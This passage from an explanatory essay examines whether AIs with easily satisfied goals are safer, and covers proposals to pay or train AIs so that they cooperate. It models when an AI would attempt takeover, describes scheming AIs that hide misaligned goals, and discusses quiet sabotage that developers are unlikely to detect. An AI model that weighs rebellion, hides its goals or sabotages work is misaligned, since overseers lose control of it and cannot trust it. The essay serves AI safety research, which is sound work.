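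The models often failed after playing competently for a long time. In one attempt at the third task, GPT-4o mini kept both quantities within ten of their targets of 100 for around 40 steps, then began to oversupply one of them, which finished 227 above its target. In another attempt it kept increasing its consumption, mostly by five units at a time, and ended almost 11,000 above target. On the fourth task, Claude 3.5 Haiku once settled into giving all ten units to the same goal and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. Telling the models that balance was beneficial improved their performance but didn't eliminate the failures.

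Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare this to a runaway optimiser. The behaviour is similar, but the cause must be different. Overshooting a target lowered the reward, so a competent maximiser would have stayed in range. Bostrom's paperclip maker goes too far because it pursues its goal so thoroughly, whereas these models stopped pursuing theirs. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have been copying their own recent actions or falling back on an assumption that more is better, but did not test either explanation.

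Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta also published no overall failure rates. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post about the same experiments, they explain that attempts went wrong at different steps and with different quantities, so averaging would hide the pattern. Some attempts succeeded to the end, but models that went wrong usually didn't recover. The published examples are selected failures, so they show that such failures happen, but not how common they are.

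The only task both models handled well was keeping a single quantity near a target, which is also the task closest to an easily satisfied goal. Adding a second target caused trouble, even though the two targets were independent and the models had unlimited resources for both. Both models date from 2024 and are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, which may do better.

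## Do easily satisfied goals make an AI easier to cooperate with?

An AI that could lose a fight with humans has to compare what it could expect from rebelling with what it would get by cooperating. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that the usual worries about resource-hungry AIs apply less to one that might defeat humanity but can't be confident of it. Its lower chance of success gives it less reason to fight. Shulman suggested that developers who can't make AIs robustly safe might still reduce the risk by building AIs whose demands take few resources to meet, and by making credible commitments that narrow the gap between what an AI gets from cooperating and what it would get from winning.

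### When cooperation pays

Suppose again that victory is worth 1 to an AI and defeat 0, and that the AI also gets 0 if it cooperates and humans then fail to pay. Its trust is its own estimate of the probability that they will pay. The AI cooperates if its trust multiplied by the value of the payment exceeds its chance of winning.

| AI | Payment | Trust | Cooperates if its chance of winning is below |
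|---|---|---|---|
| Satiable | Enough to give it 0.99 | 90% | 89% |
| Satiable | Enough to give it 0.99 | 50% | 49.5% |
| Linear | A millionth of all resources | 90% | 0.9 in a million |
| Linear | Half of all resources | 90% | 45% |

No payment can be worth more than 1 to an AI, so neither kind will cooperate once its chance of winning exceeds its trust that humans will pay. Below that point, humans can make up for a linear AI's distrust by offering it more. This hardly works with a satiable AI if the current offer is already worth 0.99 to it, because the largest possible offer adds only another 0.01. Humans have to make that AI more confident that they will pay.

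In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon considered an AI whose goal is capped at more copies of a particular genome than the universe can hold. The AI may rely on a tiny chance that undiscovered physics will provide vastly more resources. It might still settle for a modest share of the universe, since owning all of it wouldn't make its physics experiments proportionally more likely to succeed.

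### How much a promise changes

The AI researcher Lukas Finnveden examined in 2025 which AIs would respond to offers of payment. The hardest case is a group of AIs that act as one and value each additional unit of resources equally. Suppose humans sincerely offer them half of all future resources but have only a 50% chance of following through, and the AIs halve the offer's value again because they can't fully trust the evidence they see. The offer is worth 12.5% of future resources to them, enough to prevent a takeover attempt with a 10% chance of success. Humanity would give up a quarter of future resources on average, and Finnveden was hesitant about offering so much.

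He was more optimistic about linear AIs that have different goals and can't easily coordinate. They would have to trust one another to share the winnings, which may be no easier than trusting humans. If 20 such AIs planned to divide everything equally after a takeover with a 50% chance of success, each could expect 2.5% of all resources. Humans could beat that by offering 3% to one AI for exposing the plot, provided the AI thought they were more than about 83% likely to keep their promise.

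Finnveden argued that an AI content with a millionth of the universe may expect to get it without any promise. In most futures that humans control, he expects many different people to have some power. If an AI had helped prevent a takeover in the hope of being repaid, perhaps one person in a thousand would want to give it a thousandth of their resources, and these gifts would total about a millionth of all resources. A strong promise might raise the AI's confidence that it would be repaid by only ten percentage points or so. A promise therefore adds less, but satiable goals remain just as useful for safety, since the AI would have a reason to cooperate either way.

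An AI whose utility is the logarithm of its resources might behave in much the same way. Finnveden used an estimate that the universe has the resources to support 10^54 human lives. A millionth of those resources, split among a billion AIs, would give each enough for 10^39 lives, and a tenth would give each enough for 10^44. To an AI with logarithmic utility, going from almost nothing to the smaller share is worth about eight times as much as going from the smaller share to the larger.

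Promises matter more if only the developer can give the AI what it wants, such as control over all future copies of itself. They might also matter for an AI with one insatiable desire among many. Finnveden considered an AI that gets half its possible utility from something that takes few resources to provide, and half from its share of the universe. It already expects to receive the first half, so it would rebel only if its chance of winning were above 50%. Promising it an extra 1% of the universe raises that threshold to 50.5%. For an AI that values only its share of the universe, and values it linearly, the same promise raises the threshold from 0 to 1%. If every chance of winning is equally likely, the promise prevents fewer attempts by the mixed AI, but those attempts would have succeeded about half the time, so it prevents about 50 times as many successful takeovers as it does with the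 linear AI. Finnveden thought that this assumption favoured the mixed AI in the comparison, since real chances are more likely to be close to 0 or 100%.

### Deals with AIs that want more

An AI doesn't need easily satisfied goals to make a deal if it has little hope of taking control. *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is about AIs that hide their misaligned goals but have at most a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. More capable systems will soon replace such an AI. It could help a successor take over, but the successor might have different goals and no reason to help it in return. Humans could instead put money in a foundation that represents the AI's interests, in return for the AI doing honest safety research or providing evidence of its own misalignment.

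Suppose an early AI with linear utility expects to get 0.1% of the future if it does nothing, and its help would reduce the chance of a later takeover by ten percentage points. If it were 90% confident that humans would keep their promise, it would accept slightly more than 0.11% of the future, far less than its help is worth to humans. A commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* thought the case for offers was extremely strong if some of these AIs had bounded utility even at the scale of the universe, because securing their cooperation would take so little of it. Finnveden's argument suggests that an offer would change fewer of these AIs' decisions than the commenter's reasoning implies, but even a small increase in trust could be worthwhile when the offer takes so little.

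In its 2026 proposal, Forethought recommends training AIs to be risk-averse about resources, whatever their final goals are. With the steeper of the two utility functions described earlier, an AI that has a 50% chance of taking over the universe would cooperate for $394 if it thought it had a 51% chance of being paid. That is equivalent to about ten cents a day, with future payments discounted by 10% a year. Forethought advises paying many times more, in case developers misjudge the AI. But the utility function shouldn't be too steep, because an extremely risk-averse AI would rather steal $10 with near certainty than cooperate for a less certain $394.

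Training would have to use small gambles, and the results would have to carry over to enormous ones. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (2026) reports that, after training on low-stakes worked examples, the small model Qwen3-8B chose the safe option in about 65% of choices with astronomically high stakes, up from 2.45%. It still failed to choose safely about a third of the time. The choices were also hypothetical, so they are only indirect evidence of what an AI would do with a real chance to seize power.

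Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, instead trained models to behave as though they were always given a written description of a risk-averse character. Two Gemma models followed the description about as well as models that were given it, while two Qwen models improved much less on the main test. When the researchers changed the question format, the best of the Qwen models trained this way beat those trained on worked examples, but the Gemma models had no such advantage. All four models also became more inclined towards immediate reward.

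Larger models are already somewhat risk-averse. According to *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash valued gambles at about 5% below their average payout at the lowest stakes and roughly 15% below at stakes of $10 million. This is much weaker than the risk aversion Forethought envisions. An AI with Forethought's steeper utility function would give up at most $69 for a 50% chance of any prize, however large.

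### Satisfying the preferences an AI already has

Forethought proposes shaping an AI's preferences during training. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026), by Alex Mallen, instead proposes satisfying the unintended preferences that training has already produced, when they are easy to satisfy. Mallen compares these preferences to hunger, which is no sign of bad character but would lead almost anyone to lie or steal if that were the only way to eat.

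To find the right payment, developers take a typical task and offer the AI a choice between a guaranteed payment, perhaps with a bonus for doing the task well, and a 99% chance of whichever easily provided thing it most wants. If it loses the gamble, it gets a neutral outcome, such as no payment or an average score. Developers adjust the guaranteed payment until the AI is roughly indifferent between the two options. If the neutral outcome is worth 0 to the AI and the thing it most wants is worth 1, the payment is worth about 0.99.

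Developers repeat this with different tasks, since the right reward may vary between them. Then, whenever they use the AI, they give it the reward unless they catch it undermining their control. They have to make the experimental offers honestly and deliver what the AI chooses, or it will have no reason to reveal what it wants.

The main candidate for this treatment is an AI that seeks reward, meaning the score that developers use to reinforce behaviour in training. Mallen cites various signs of such motives in existing models. Developers can give a high score using almost no resources. Even if the AI wanted the score to change its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), developers could update a copy and never use it for real work. This would fail if the AI cared about influencing the version in use, or wanted reward only as a means to long-term power.

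The method also suits reward-seeking because developers can repeat the choice with each task. An AI that wanted developers to store its weights permanently would be harder to test, because they would make that decision only once. They would have to rely on hypothetical questions or on what the AI said about itself.

Mallen tried the procedure informally on Claude Opus 4.6 after showing it a draft of the proposal. The task was to explain why the Stamp Act mattered to the American Revolution. The model could choose either a $50 donation to charity, plus $5 for good work, or a 90% chance of getting whatever cheap thing it most wanted.

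In the first of two samples, Mallen capped the second option at $50, so the guaranteed donation was at least as good. The model took the donation but doubted that it had stable preferences. In the second sample, Mallen raised the cap to $60, and the model declined to choose, saying that an answer would give him bad data. According to a summary of its reasoning, it denied being "a reward-seeker that secretly wants a number to go up". Mallen suspected that the model saw such preferences as unwelcome. Two samples can't establish what the model wants, but they illustrate how hard it may be to find out.

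### Ambitions that payment doesn't satisfy

The indifference test measures only the value of things that developers are willing to give. An AI may also have a hidden ambition that no small concession would satisfy. In Mallen's example, 90% of an AI's motivation is easy to satisfy and 10% is ambitious. Once developers have satisfied the easy part, the AI may act mostly on its ambition, much as people who oppose a government have more time to organise against it when they aren't struggling to find food.

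The payment would still discourage open rebellion. If the payment made up 90% of the AI's possible utility and the AI were 90% confident of receiving it, cooperating would be worth 81% of that utility, so the AI would rebel only if its chance of winning were above 81%. Quiet sabotage is a more serious problem. The payment gives the AI little reason to avoid acts that developers are very unlikely to detect, because such acts hardly put the payment at risk.

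Mallen replies that helping developers honestly is less likely to look subversive than seeking power, so an AI's fear of losing what developers give it still favours its better motives over its ambitions. He accepts that hidden ambitions could be a decisive reason not to meet an AI's easily satisfied preferences. Developers would need good evidence that almost all of the AI's unintended preferences are easily satisfied, which is harder to get than evidence that some of them are.

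### Whether the AI believes the offer

Developers control most of what an AI sees and can make fake offers, so the AI has reason to doubt real ones. Salamon observed that promises are easier to trust when they are small or when humans can keep them quickly. A satiable AI needs only small payments, so developers could build a long record of making them. They could also set up a legally independent foundation to make the payments, as Redwood Research suggests, so the AI wouldn't have to rely on the company alone.

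Finnveden added that an AI able to take over would probably understand the world well, so it might be able to tell real commitments from false ones. Developers couldn't count on this if the AI's knowledge of the world came mainly from them.

Outsiders could also try to buy the AI's help. Forethought argues that the risk-averse AIs it describes would prefer a 51% chance of $394 from their developers to a 50% chance of the universe from someone else. This protection fails if the AI trusts an outsider more than its developers, because the outsider could then win it over with an equally small sum.

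### Whether the AI would still work hard

An AI that is sure of getting 0.99 of a possible reward of 1 has only 0.01 left to gain. If it minds the extra effort more than it values that 0.01, it will do only enough to keep the 0.99. Mallen gives the example of an AI that wants the reward and so keeps trying after its code has failed its tests ten times. With most of the reward guaranteed, it might give up sooner. Commenters on his drafts disagreed about this more than about anything else. Some thought the AI would almost certainly become less useful, and others couldn't see why it would.

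Forethought points out that diminishing utility, which describes how an agent chooses between gambles, doesn't by itself make the agent lazy. An agent that doesn't mind effort will work as hard for its thousandth dollar as for its first, and training might produce such an agent. Mallen suggests training a satisfied AI to recover any lost performance, but worries that the AI might get used to its payments and stop being content with them.

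Satisfying an AI could also improve its work where developers can't easily check the result, as in much safety research. An AI that wants a high score has a reason to make poor work look good. If it already has the score and also wants to help, it can concentrate on the work. Mallen thinks this may be the best use of his proposal in the near future, while AIs are too weak to take over but developers rely on them for safety research. Developers could measure the effect on ordinary tasks before using the method widely, but it would be harder to measure on the tasks where they most need help.

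### When the AI becomes much stronger

Once an AI is almost certain it would win, it is unlikely to be even more confident that it can trust humans. Redwood Research and Forethought both accept that payments would then stop working. They hope to get enough help from weaker AIs beforehand to make later ones safe. A weaker AI might still rebel by mistake if it overestimated its chances. Even an AI that is cautious about a lottery with stated odds may be less cautious when judging its own abilities.

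Payments could also postpone rebellions until they are likely to succeed, so humans would lose the warning that an early failure would give. Replying to a reader who raised this, Forethought said that an AI paid to reveal its misalignment could give a similar warning without the damage. Another commenter doubted this, expecting people to take a failed takeover much more seriously than complicated evidence from a deal in a laboratory. How much the loss of these warnings matters depends on how many early rebellions would have failed harmlessly.

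In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) models humans and a far more capable AI bargaining over resources. If the AI doesn't care about humans, they stay as well off as they were before AI only while it needs something they supply, or while they can impose losses on it that are large compared with what it can produce. Otherwise they depend on its concern for them. If the AI's goals are insatiable, the concern needed to keep humans that well off approaches perfect alignment as its capability grows.

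In Mohseni's model, the AI can always achieve more of its goal with more resources, so these results don't directly apply to an AI with a capped goal. Such an AI could leave humans nearly everything and lose little itself, so even a slight concern for humans might be enough for it to do so.
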